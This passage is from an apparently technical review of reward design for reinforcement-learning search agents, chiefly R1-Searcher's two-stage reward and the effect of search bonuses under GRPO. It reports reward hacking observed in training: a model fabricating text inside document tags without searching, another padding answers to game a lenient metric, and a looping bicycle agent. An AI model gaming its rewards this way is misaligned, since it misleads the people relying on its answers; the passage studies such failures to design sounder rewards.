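Searching also takes up turns and fills the model's context, so a rollout that searches is more likely to end without an answer. If only half of the rollouts that search finish, 60% of the finished ones must be correct to match the accuracy of a model that answers from memory and is right 30% of the time.

In the collapse that Sun and colleagues observed, half of the rollouts were failing to reach an answer shortly before searching stopped, so unfinished rollouts are a plausible cause. But exact match was still higher at that point than after searching stopped, so by that measure answering from memory was not yet the better choice.

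During training, the team earned the reward if any of five candidate answers was right, whereas the exact-match scores allow only one. The extra candidates can't help a rollout that never reaches the answering stage, so they may have favoured rollouts that skipped the search, though this is a guess from the published set-up. But heavy searching doesn't have to leave questions unanswered. The full method averaged 5.39 searches per question, and only 0.68% of its rollouts lacked a usable answer.

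Zeng and colleagues tested how training should treat rollouts that hit the limit on tokens or turns before finishing, which made up 10–15% of rollouts in their runs. The standard recipe used these rollouts to compute the group's advantages but left them out of the update. When the researchers counted them as failures instead, average F1 on multi-hop questions fell from 0.650 to 0.631, and the score on WebWalkerQA, a set of harder web questions, fell from 0.474 to 0.432. They don't report whether this penalty also made the agent search less.

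Developers of vision agents use similar fixes. *Video-o3* (2026), which describes a video agent, sets the advantage to zero for any rollout that exceeds its limits. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that overlong rollouts made training unstable and interfered with learning to use tools, so its method removes them too. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) instead gives a reward of −1 to an agent that runs out of turns without submitting an answer. An agent can avoid that penalty by guessing early, so the penalty further discourages long searches.

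### Why searching doesn't come back

Once searching is rare, it can stay rare even after the original cause is gone. In the two-choice model, p(1 − p) is then close to zero, so training barely increases searching even if searching has become much better. If searching improves accuracy by 0.20, the gradient is 0.05 when half the rollouts search and 0.0002 when one in a thousand does, which is 250 times smaller.

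If no rollout in a group searches, GRPO compares answers from memory only with each other. This can still improve those answers, which raises aₘ, but it gives the model no training signal for searching. Updates to the shared weights might even make the model worse at searching.

The figures in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* fit this explanation. They imply that ReTool's rollouts were right about 28% of the time with the tool and 50% without it, while TACA's were right about 55% of the time with the tool and 25% without it. Each model did better with the approach it used more. The comparison can't show whether the higher accuracy or the heavier use came first, and the models may have used the tool on different kinds of questions. But it does suggest how two runs from the same starting model could settle into opposite habits.

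The gradient also vanishes when p is close to 1, because an agent that always searches produces no answers from memory to compare with its searched ones. Always searching can therefore be as stable as never searching, which may be why the released Search-R1 agent searches on every question.

Better credit assignment alone can't restart searching once it has completely stopped. For example, TACA's comparison between tool use and direct answers is zero whenever all the rollouts for a question make the same choice. Even a reward for the search call itself has nothing to reinforce until a rollout contains a search. Developers first have to get searches back into the rollouts, such as by changing the prompt, forcing some rollouts to search, or fine-tuning the model on search transcripts.

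## What did R1-Searcher's first stage reward, and what does the paper show?

A reward for search calls can work only while some rollouts still contain them, so the natural time to give it is at the start of training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *R1-Searcher* with two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B. Stage 1 of their training rewards searching and correct format, regardless of the answer. Stage 2 drops the search reward and scores the answer.

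The paper calls both stages "outcome-based", apparently because the reward applies to the finished rollout and not to individual steps. But a right answer adds nothing to the Stage 1 reward, so that reward isn't outcome-based in the usual sense. The paper also says the method needs no cold start, which means no supervised cold start, since Stage 1 is itself a way of getting through the cold start.

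### Stage 1: half a point for searching, half for format

Song and colleagues first sorted questions from the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA training sets by how many rollouts Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with a search tool, needed to answer each one correctly. They labeled a question easy if it took fewer than 10 rollouts, medium if it took 10 to 20, and difficult if it took more than 20. Stage 1 uses 350 medium questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 150 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 16 rollouts per question.

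A rollout earns 0.5 if it makes at least one search and another 0.5 if its format is correct, which gives four possible cases:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| At least one search | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No search | 0.5 | 0 |

On the perfume question, a rollout that searches for "perfume", finds nothing useful and answers "Houston" earns the full 1.0. A rollout that correctly answers "McComb, Mississippi" without searching earns 0.5. Searches after the first earn nothing, so the reward encourages neither unnecessary calls nor the second search that a two-hop question needs.

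The first searches have to come from the prompt. The base model's prompt explains the query tags and states, with emphasis, that the model can search for uncertain knowledge if necessary. It also includes instructions to use only keywords and to cover a single fact in each query.

Stage 1 is short, with 5,600 rollouts. If each weight update uses 256 rollouts, as the published batch size suggests, Stage 1 takes about 22 updates and Stage 2 about 500.

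The README in the *R1-searcher* code repository gives two conflicting descriptions of the Stage 1 reward. One adds 0.5 to the answer reward if the model searches and the format is correct, while the other uses only a format reward. The paper explicitly rules out an answer reward at this stage, and its version is probably right. If the answer did count, a perfect answer from memory would earn 1.0 and the pointless search for "perfume" only 0.5, which would reverse the ranking above.

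### Stage 2, and why format has to come first

Stage 2 uses 8,148 questions, 4,561 from HotpotQA and 3,587 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. About 55% are difficult, the rest are medium, and none are easy. The reward is the F1 score of the answer, minus 2 if the format is wrong.

That penalty is large for a score that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. A perfect answer in the wrong format gets −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer in the right format. An agent that still makes formatting mistakes when it searches may therefore score higher by not searching.

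Suppose an agent averages an F1 of 0.6 when it searches but breaks the format in 15% of those rollouts, and suppose that a broken rollout earns no F1. Its expected reward from searching is:

0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.21

If the same agent can answer from memory with an F1 of 0.30 and no formatting mistakes, training will push it away from searching, even though its searched answers score twice as high. With mistakes in only 5% of rollouts, searching earns an average of 0.47, well above the 0.30 from memory. The two choices earn the same reward at an error rate of about 11.5%. If rollouts with formatting mistakes kept their F1 score, an agent with a 15% error rate would earn 0.30 from searching, the same as from memory.

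These rates are invented, since Song and colleagues don't report how often either model broke the format. But a model that searches has more chances to break it, because every query needs its own pair of tags.

The calculation is a good argument for practising the format before the penalty starts, but a weaker one for rewarding the search itself. The best argument for rewarding both is that a format reward alone may not give the model any practice at writing queries. With the search bonus added, the model can earn the full reward only by searching in the correct format. This argument is plausible but needs testing.

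### The format rules and the cheating behind them

A rollout has to meet three requirements to count as correctly formatted:

- The reasoning and the answer each go inside their own tags, and the answer tags contain only a short final answer.
- The text contains nothing garbled or unreadable.
- Each query goes inside query tags, and the model doesn't write documents of its own without searching.

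Song and colleagues tightened the rules as they saw models misbehave. They banned models from writing documents after one skipped the query and put made-up text inside document tags. Rewarding only the answer can't discourage this, because a remembered answer in a fake document scores as well as one from a real search.

The other two rules also match problems that Song and colleagues reported. When they turned off the KL penalty, a term that keeps a model close to its starting point, the base model sometimes produced nonsense late in training. They still left the penalty off for the published Qwen agent and relied on the format rules. The short-answer rule matches a problem with cover exact match (CEM), a score that counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer anywhere. When they used CEM as the reward, the model often wrote long answers that included the right one along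 with irrelevant material.

### How well the trained agents did

Song and colleagues tested the agents on four multi-hop question sets. According to the README, they used 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and all 125 from Bamboogle. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. ReARTeR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, explores many lines of reasoning for each question at test time.

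| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, Qwen-2.5-7B | 75.0 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 31.4 |
| R1-Searcher, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 62.8 | 54.4 | 28.2 |
| ReARTeR, GPT-4o-mini | 50.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| ReARTeR, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 25.2 |
| Standard retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 9.8 |

Both agents did very well on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also supplied their training questions. On the two sets they hadn't trained on, they only matched ReARTeR with GPT-4o-mini to within two points, which is still a good result for models this small. The Llama agent beat ReARTeR with the same Llama model by 31 and 26 points on the sets it had trained on, but by only 6 and 3 points on the others.

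The paper's headline gains of 48.2% on HotpotQA and 21.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA are relative, equivalent to 24.4 and 11.6 points. The discussion of results presents them as a comparison between methods using the same Llama model, but the numbers match the Qwen agent's gains over ReARTeR with GPT-4o-mini. The discussion also gives a 4.0% gain on Bamboogle, but the table shows a tie there, and the figure fits MuSiQue instead.

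R1-Searcher's results are good evidence that the full method works. They can't show how much of the improvement came from Stage 1, because none of the baselines is an agent that learned to search through reinforcement learning with rewards for its answers alone.

Song and colleagues also tried the Qwen agent with Google in place of the local copy of Wikipedia, using GPT-4o-mini to summarise the web pages for the agent. Its CEM score on Bamboogle rose from 52.8% (66 right answers) to 62.4% (78). The agent could therefore use a search engine it had never trained with, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised what Wikipedia passages look like.

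The test doesn't show why the score rose. Google may have found better pages, and GPT-4o-mini may have done some of the agent's reading by summarizing them. Song and colleagues don't report scores with the same tools for the untrained Qwen model or for one that skipped Stage 1, so the test doesn't show whether the search bonus helped.

*R1-Searcher* also compares its online result with *Search-o1* (2025), which uses the much larger reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and scored 56.0%. The reported 11.4% advantage is again relative, and amounts to eight questions out of 125. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the ranking could easily change on another sample.

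### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Song and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example search transcripts. They collected 4,768 successful transcripts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 4,268 of which included a search, and fine-tuned both models on them for three passes. The table gives average CEM over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

| | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised training (%) |
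|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 60.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.2 | 48.2 |

After reading the outputs, Song and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models wrote queries, but less relevant ones and at worse times. In their example, the question is when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The fine-tuned model wrongly identified him from memory as George III, searched for the date of George III's death, and gave it as the answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king's name, found William IV, and then looked up the right date.

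The fine-tuned model's failed attempt would probably have earned the full 1.0 in Stage 1, because it contains a search and appears to be correctly formatted. If the rewards caused the better behaviour, it must have come mainly from Stage 2, where the wrong date would have scored badly.

A ten-point gap on both models is substantial, but the comparison is uneven. The supervised transcripts came from a 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger teacher might have produced better ones. Reinforcement learning also used about 8,500 questions, with 16 attempts at each.

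In this experiment, Song and colleagues used supervised training as a replacement for reinforcement learning. They didn't test it as a cold start before reinforcement learning, though their later method, *R1-Searcher++* (2025), begins with a supervised cold start.

### The answer reward, the questions and the algorithm

Stage 2 could use a different score for the answer. Song and colleagues trained the Qwen model with three versions, and these are the CEM results:

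| Answer reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| CEM | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The agents trained with F1 and CEM rewards scored about the same, while the one trained with EM scored far lower. Song and colleagues suggest that EM is too strict for open-ended answers. That doesn't explain why the EM-trained agent was only about three points behind the F1-trained agent on HotpotQA but scored less than half as high on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

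The result also conflicts with other work. Jin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model successfully on EM alone, and Xu and colleagues got better results from EM than from F1.

The three rewards were on different scales, which complicates the comparison. A wrong answer earned −1 under EM and CEM but 0 under F1, so the format penalty under EM and CEM was half as large relative to the gap between a right and a wrong answer. But CEM did well, so scale can't fully explain EM's poor result. EM may just have had a bad run.

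In the difficulty experiment, Song and colleagues replaced the difficult training questions with medium ones and trained the Qwen model again. It made fewer searches and wrote shorter responses than the model trained on difficult questions. This is direct evidence from a text search agent that the choice of training questions affects how often an agent searches. For easy questions, that effect had mostly been inferred.

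Song and colleagues measured difficulty with the search tool switched on, so a "difficult" question is one that the model usually gets wrong even when it can search. Such questions may just need more steps, so the experiment doesn't quite test whether easy questions let a model rely on memory. The model trained without difficult questions also kept searching, so the amount of searching changed but didn't collapse.

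The difficult questions had a small effect on accuracy, and its exact size is uncertain. Average CEM was 60.8% with them and 58.8% without them. But all three 2WikiMultiHopQA scores for the run without difficult questions are identical to those in other tables for the main Qwen agent, which did train on them. This could be a copying error. On the other two sets, scores were higher with the difficult questions, by 3.6 points on HotpotQA and by 1.6 points, or two questions, on Bamboogle.

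Variety in the training questions seems to matter more. Training on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA gave an average CEM of 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for HotpotQA alone and 43.6% for 2WikiMultiHopQA alone. The agent trained on both also searched more.

The agent trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA earned higher rewards during training than the one trained only on HotpotQA, yet it did worse on the 2WikiMultiHopQA test questions (47.5% against 54.3%). Song and colleagues suspect overfitting. A rising reward curve in Stage 2 therefore does not by itself show that an agent is getting better at searching.

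The choice of algorithm made little difference to average accuracy. The main experiments used Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, doesn't use a second network to predict rewards. When Llama was trained in both stages, GRPO averaged 59.0% and Reinforce++ 58.9%. GRPO led to more searches and longer responses. It answered seven more questions correctly on Bamboogle but did worse on the two familiar sets.

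### The evidence for Stage 1

Only one sentence in the paper describes what happened without Stage 1, and it appears in a list of problems that came up during work on the format rules. Song and colleagues write that for Llama "omitting the Stage-1 training causes the model to bypass retrieval entirely" and answer questions directly instead. They don't report its accuracy, when it stopped searching, or how many times they tried this. They also don't say how often either model searched before and after Stage 1, so readers can't tell how much those few updates changed.

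The observation is believable. Researchers usually notice when a search agent makes no searches, and Sun and Kazakov's Llama-3.1-8B model also stopped using its knowledge-graph tool, even though most of its reward was for using the tool. If Llama models do tend to stop using their tools, a bonus won't necessarily prevent it.

Even if the observation is right, it doesn't show that the search bonus kept Llama searching. Skipping Stage 1 removes both the search reward and the format reward, and Song and colleagues report no run that separates them. Llama would have gone straight into Stage 2, where each formatting mistake loses 2 points, without having practised the format. By the arithmetic above, this could be enough to make answering from memory the better choice. If so, Stage 1 solved a problem that Stage 2 created, and a smaller format penalty might have worked just as well.

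Llama's earlier training doesn't show whether formatting mistakes were the cause. As an instruct model, it should have been fairly good at following the prompt's format, which makes such mistakes a less likely cause. But these tags were probably new to it, and an error rate of 12% would have been enough in the invented example.

There is no equivalent test for Qwen. According to the README, a base model's capability largely determines whether it can start reinforcement learning from scratch. This suggests that the developers saw differences between models, but the README gives no figures. Jin and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B base model learned to search without a search bonus, but their reward had no penalty for bad format, so their result doesn't show that Qwen could have skipped Stage 1 in R1-Searcher's recipe.

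Four versions of the training would separate these explanations: one without Stage 1, and three in which Stage 1 used only the format reward, only the search reward, or both. Each would need several runs on both models, with a record of how many rollouts included a search. If Llama kept searching after a Stage 1 that rewarded only format, it would not have needed the search bonus. If it kept searching only when Stage 1 rewarded searches, that would be experimental evidence for the bonus, which the paper lacks.

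## How do search bonuses differ, and what does each do to the training signal?

Song and colleagues gave the same half point for any search, during a training stage when the answer didn't affect the reward. Other developers add a conditional bonus to the reward for the answer. Some bonuses require a correct answer, some depend on the number of searches, and some end once the model uses its tool often enough. A little algebra shows what these conditions do and suggests that one published bonus has almost no effect.

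### How large a bonus has to be

In the two-choice model, the agent searches with probability p, and its accuracy is aₛ with a search and aₘ from memory. If every rollout that searches also earns a bonus b, the gradient with respect to the preference for searching becomes:

p(1 − p)(aₛ + b − aₘ)

With a bonus b, the agent learns to search more often if aₛ + b > aₘ, where aₛ is its accuracy when it searches and aₘ is its accuracy when it answers from memory. Once the developers remove the bonus, the condition is aₛ > aₘ again, so the agent keeps searching only if practice has made searching more accurate than memory.

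The table applies this to Agent A from the earlier illustration. At first, Agent A searches in half of its rollouts, and its accuracy is 0.20 when it searches and 0.30 when it answers from memory.

| Bonus | Lowest share of rollouts that search (%) | Step at which searching overtakes memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,350 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 264 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 161 |

A bonus of 0.05 covers only half of the initial gap, so the agent still searches less at first. But the decline is slow enough for the agent to keep practising, which is sufficient here.

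Suppose the developers give the 0.10 bonus and later withdraw it. If they withdraw it at step 161, the share of rollouts that search keeps rising. If they withdraw it at step 92, when search accuracy has reached only 0.25, the share falls from 63% to 50% before it recovers. If they withdraw it at step 49, the share falls from 54% to 16% and starts to recover only around step 360. Both recoveries depend on the assumption that practice eventually makes searching better than memory. If search accuracy levelled off at 0.28, the agent would drift back to answering from memory after any withdrawal, because memory would still be the better option.

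### Why the size of a bonus often cancels out

Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, a larger bonus doesn't always have a larger effect.

Take a group of eight rollouts that all give the right answer, two of them after searching. Without a bonus, every advantage is zero. A bonus of 0.1 gives two rewards of 1.1 and six of 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The advantages are:

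- with a search: (1.1 − 1.025) / 0.0433 = +1.73
- without a search: (1 − 1.025) / 0.0433 = −0.58

With a bonus of 0.5, the mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The size of the bonus cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so a bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

In this group, training makes six right answers less likely only because the model answered from memory. If all eight answers had been wrong, the advantages would be identical, and training would reinforce two wrong answers because the model searched first. Such groups aren't rare. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, all eight rollouts are right in 43% of groups, and if it gets the question right 10% of the time, all eight are wrong just as often.

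When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the size of the bonus matters. In the next example, two of the eight rollouts search and answer wrongly. The other six answer from memory, and three of them are right.

| Bonus | Searched, wrong | From memory, right | From memory, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | +1.29 | −0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.15 | −1.15 |
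| 1.0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

A bonus of 0.1 has little effect here. At 0.5, training no longer discourages the failed searches, and at 1.0 it reinforces them as strongly as right answers. So a small flat bonus mainly affects training on questions that are too easy or too hard for the answer reward to provide a training signal.

DAPO, a common modification of GRPO, can remove even that effect. As Lin and colleagues describe it, DAPO filters out questions on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) describes the filter as rejecting groups in which, for example, all the rewards are identical. A bonus makes the rewards in an all-right group differ, so the second version of the filter would keep the group and the first would remove it. Whether a search bonus affects training on these groups therefore depends on which version of DAPO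 a developer uses.

When all eight rollouts in a group search, a flat bonus adds the same amount, b, to every reward. The mean rises by b and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus. A flat bonus can therefore teach an agent to search every time, but not what to search for. It changes a group's advantages only if some rollouts search and others don't. With eight rollouts per group, this happens in 99% of groups when half of all rollouts search, but in only 15% when 2% or 98% do.

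### Penalties for not searching

Some developers, including Xu and colleagues, subtract points from rollouts that don't search. Under GRPO this is the same as a flat bonus for searching. Subtracting 0.1 from rollouts without a search creates the same difference as adding 0.1 to rollouts with one, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences between rollouts affect training. The two can differ if some rollouts get a fixed reward, such as −1 for a broken format, because the penalty leaves the other rollouts 0.1 closer to that value than the bonus would.

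Yang and colleagues tried penalizing their video agent for skipping its tool. Tool calls had dropped to zero without the penalty and continued with it, but the rollouts were still poorly formatted. Their final recipe included a reward for well-formed calls. Removing that reward reduced tool use in training and lowered accuracy on all six test sets, for example from 60.4% to 57.2% on LongVideoBench.

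### Paying only when the answer is right

A flat bonus rewards a useless search followed by a wrong answer. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, avoid this with a conditional bonus for a model that can zoom in on parts of an image. The total reward is:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

The first two terms of the reward score the answer and the format. The third adds a bonus if the answer is right and the model zoomed in at least once. Under the same rule, a search agent would no longer earn the bonus for searching "perfume" and then wrongly answering "Houston", but it would still earn it for an equally pointless search followed by the correct answer, "McComb, Mississippi", recalled from memory.

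In the two-choice model, a conditional bonus makes the agent search more often if aₛ(1 + b) > aₘ. With Agent A's starting accuracies of 0.20 and 0.30, b has to exceed 0.5, five times what a flat bonus needs. Later in training, a much smaller bonus is enough. If searching is right 80% of the time and memory 85%, a bonus of 0.1 raises the expected reward for searching to 0.88, which pushes the agent towards the less accurate choice. A conditional bonus therefore has more effect as the agent becomes more accurate, even though the agent needs it most in the cold start.

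The conditional bonus improves on the flat one when every answer in a group is wrong, because it then has no effect. But in the group of eight right answers, it still gives +1.73 to those that searched and −0.58 to those that didn't, so it still favours searching on easy questions. This fits a result from Kim and colleagues, who added a bonus of this type to an image agent and saw its tool use rise from about 20% of rollouts to 100%. Zheng and colleagues limit the problem by discarding training questions that the starting model always gets right or always gets wrong, but a question can still become easy during training.

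When every rollout searches, the conditional bonus multiplies the reward for right answers by 1 + b and leaves wrong answers at zero. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor, so the conditional bonus adds no more to the training signal than a flat bonus does.

### Paying only when searching was necessary

*Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition for a text agent that searches the live web. Every correct rollout of a question earns an extra 1.0, but only if at least one rollout that searched is correct and none is correct without searching.

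This bonus should have almost no effect under GRPO, although it leaves easy questions alone, as it seems a search bonus should. Suppose four of eight rollouts search, two of those four are right, and all the rollouts without a search are wrong. The answer rewards are 1, 1 and six zeros, which give advantages of +1.73 for the right rollouts and −0.58 for the rest. The bonus raises the two rewards of 1 to 2, but the advantages stay the same.

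The same thing happens whenever the condition holds. All the right rollouts must have searched, so they all get the bonus and none of the wrong ones do. The bonus therefore only doubles the answer rewards, and GRPO removes the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation. The argument applies to *Pangu DeepDiver*, whose advantage formula includes that division and whose graders mark each answer right or wrong.

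The bonus can still matter when there is also a format reward. If correct format were also worth one point, a right answer in the wrong format would tie with a wrong answer in the right format, at 1 point each. The bonus would break the tie in favour of the right answer. But this strengthens the answer reward relative to the format reward without giving the agent a separate reason to search.

On the paper's own web questions, the Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with the full method averaged 1.85 rounds of search per question after a supervised cold start and 2.51 after reinforcement learning. By this arithmetic, most of the increase probably came from the answer reward and the harder questions. A run without the bonus would have settled this, but Shi and colleagues include none in their main experiments.

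### Paying for more than one search

None of the bonuses so far distinguishes one search from three. Sun and colleagues paid for the number of searches when they trained the teacher for their team of agents. The reward for the teacher's search role was:

0.9 × (right answer) + 0.1 × (search score)

The search score is 0.5 for a report after one search step and 1 after two or more, so the second step adds 0.05 to the reward. This bonus can still affect training when every rollout searches, as long as some stop after one step. Sun and colleagues used it only for the teacher, not for the Searchers in the team that stopped searching.

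The small bonus that the team's Leader kept has the same weight but a higher limit. It equals 0.1 × min(C, 6)/6, where C is the number of steps in which at least one Searcher searches. Each of the first six such steps adds about 0.017.

This bonus is small next to the 0.9 for a right answer, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose five rollouts all reach the right answer, with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 search steps. Their rewards range only from 0.933 to 1.0, yet the Leader's advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, +0.71 and +1.41. On a question that the team always gets right, the Leader therefore learns to order as many search steps as the limit allows. When only some of the rollouts are right, the reward for a right answer dominates, as intended.

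In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) reward every search except the first, to teach a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to try again after a failed search. The basic version of the bonus is k(n − 1), where n is the number of searches and k is a fixed amount, although they mention that the amount could shrink with each retry. A rollout receives the bonus only if it ends with a complete pair of answer tags, but the answer between them doesn't have to be right.

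The formula also applies whether or not the earlier search failed. In the perfume example, the agent would earn k for looking up Britney Spears's birthplace, the second hop of the question, and k again for the unnecessary third search. Because the first search earns nothing, this bonus encourages a model that already searches to continue, but gives one that never searches little reason to start. However, Dao and Le also reward the model for retrieving the right passage, which it can't do without searching.

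The retry bonus is one of the few search bonuses that anyone has tested by training a text agent with and without it. On 32 held-out questions about the Apollo 3 mission, accuracy peaked at 46.9% with the bonus and 25.0% without it. This result is mildly encouraging at best. The gap amounts to 15 right answers against 8, and Dao and Le picked each version's best checkpoint using those same 32 questions. Accuracy later fell to zero in both versions, by step 450 with the bonus and by step 700 without it.

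Search rewards also appear in training for longer research reports. *DR Tulu* (2025) scores reports against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each question, and adds separate rewards for format, search and citations. As training goes on, a language model writes new rubrics, including negative ones that penalise bad habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. This is a different defence against gaming, since the developers don't have to foresee every trick when they write the reward.

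### A bonus that fades as tool use rises

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, designed a bonus that switches itself off. Their model can zoom in on images and select frames from videos. They started from a constraint: make the answers as accurate as possible, while using the tool in at least a share H of each question's rollouts and at most N times in any one rollout. They turned this into a reward:

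r + α · max(H − f, 0) · u + β · min(N − n, 0)

Here r is the answer reward and f is the share of the question's rollouts that use the tool. For each rollout, u is 1 if it uses the tool and 0 otherwise, and n is its number of tool uses. The settings were α = 0.5, H = 0.3, β = 0.05 and N = 1. The middle term is the "curiosity" bonus, and the last term subtracts 0.05 for each use after the first.

The middle term needs the u because the standard conversion of the constraint would give every rollout of a question the same adjustment, which GRPO would cancel.

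With eight rollouts per question, the bonus takes only two values:

- If one rollout uses the tool, it earns 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875.
- If two do, each earns 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.025.
- If three or more do, none of them earns anything.

The bonus fades fairly smoothly as tool use in the group rises, but on easy questions the advantage stays large and then drops abruptly to zero. If all eight answers are right and no rollout uses the tool more than once, a single tool user gets an advantage of +2.65. Two tool users get +1.73 each, even though the bonus has shrunk by more than two thirds. With three, the advantage is zero.

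In the two-choice model, the bonus sets a minimum level of tool use. If using the tool lowers accuracy by 0.05, tool use settles at about 10% of rollouts, where the average bonus offsets the drop in accuracy, so the agent can keep practising. But if the tool lowers accuracy by more than 0.0875, the bonus can't offset the drop at any level of use.

Su and colleagues report that, before any training on the tool, their starting model was right in 23.2% of the rollouts that used it and 49.5% of those that didn't. That gap is far larger than the bonus. When they began reinforcement learning from this model, apparently with the bonus in place, tool use fell from about 20% of rollouts to zero.

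They then started from a model they had fine-tuned on examples of tool use. Without the bonus, its tool use fell from about 55% of rollouts to zero in 240 updates. With the bonus, it fell for about 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then climbed to around 80%. The bonus can't directly explain that rise, because it is zero once more than 30% of a question's rollouts use the tool. The answer reward probably drove the rise, as predicted once aₛ passes aₘ. This is the clearest example of a bonus working as intended in a cold start, although the experiment involved images and video, and the model had already been fine-tuned on tool use.

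*Pixelis* (2026), which also trains an image agent, compares combinations of reward terms over three runs each. Adding only a curiosity reward made the agent use its tools more often but made its sequences of tool calls less coherent. Adding a coherence reward and a light penalty gave the best results on both measures.

### The designs side by side

The table leaves out *DR Tulu* and *Pixelis*, whose search and curiosity rewards don't fit any of these simple rules. n is the number of searches or other tool calls in a rollout.

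| Design | Extra reward | Any effect under GRPO once every rollout searches? | Tested by removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (Song and colleagues, text) | Fixed amount for any search | No | Not separately from the format reward |
| Penalty for skipping the tool (Yang and colleagues, video) | Fixed loss if n = 0 | No | Yes |
| Right answers only (Zheng and colleagues, images) | Fixed amount if the answer is right and n ≥ 1 | No | Yes, and against a flat bonus |
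| Only when searching was necessary (Shi and colleagues, text) | 1.0 for right answers if none came without a search | Only relative to the format reward | Not in the main experiments |
| Graded, for the teacher (Sun and colleagues, text) | 0.05 for one search step, 0.1 for two or more | Yes, until all reach two steps | None reported |
| Graded, for the Leader (Sun and colleagues, text) | 0.1 × min(C, 6)/6 | Yes, until all reach six steps | None reported |
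| Retries (Dao and Le, text) | k(n − 1) if the answer tags are complete | Yes, with no stated limit | Yes |
| Fading (Su and colleagues, images and video) | Up to 0.0875 while tool use is rare, minus 0.05 per extra call | Only through the penalty | Yes |

Most of the removal tests come from agents that look at images or videos. For text search, the retry bonus is the only one in the table that researchers tested by itself, and that test used 32 questions.

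### Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Researchers were adding extra rewards to help agents learn, a practice called reward shaping, long before language models could search. In an early example of how this can fail, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap.

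Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid such problems. First assign a number Φ, called the potential, to every state the agent can be in. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, each step pays the change in potential. For a rollout that passes through four states, the extra rewards add up to:

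(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The middle terms cancel. If the potential at the end is always zero, every rollout from the same starting state gets the same total bonus, −Φ₀, so the best behaviour stays the best. In the bicycle example, the potential could rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. Riding away would then lose as much bonus as riding back gains, so a loop would add nothing.

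Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best, except multiplying them by a positive number.

A search bonus doesn't fit the formula. The nearest potential would be 0.1 times the number of searches so far, which would add 0.1 to the reward for each search. But the potential has to return to zero when the rollout ends, so the last step would subtract 0.1 for every search. Real search bonuses leave out this subtraction, so they can change which behaviour gets the most reward. If an agent is right 95% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after searching, a flat bonus of 0.1 gives searching the higher expected reward.

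Capping the bonus limits how much accuracy the agent will give up to earn it. An agent that maximises its expected reward will never give up more than 0.1 in accuracy for a flat bonus of 0.1. An uncapped retry bonus has no such limit and is the most similar to the bicycle's loop, since each further search earns more, at least until the rollout runs out of space. GRPO complicates this because it doesn't exactly maximise the raw reward. When every answer in a group is right, a tiny bonus affects training as much as a large one.

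Subtracting the bonus at the end of a rollout would make it safe but useless for most of these agents, because ordinary GRPO uses only the rollout's total reward, which would be the same as without the bonus. A potential-based bonus could still help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. With one reward per rollout, a bonus gets an agent that rarely searches to search more only by rewarding searches beyond what its answers justify, so the developers have to decide when to remove it.

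## Do search bonuses teach useful retrieval or only ritual calls?

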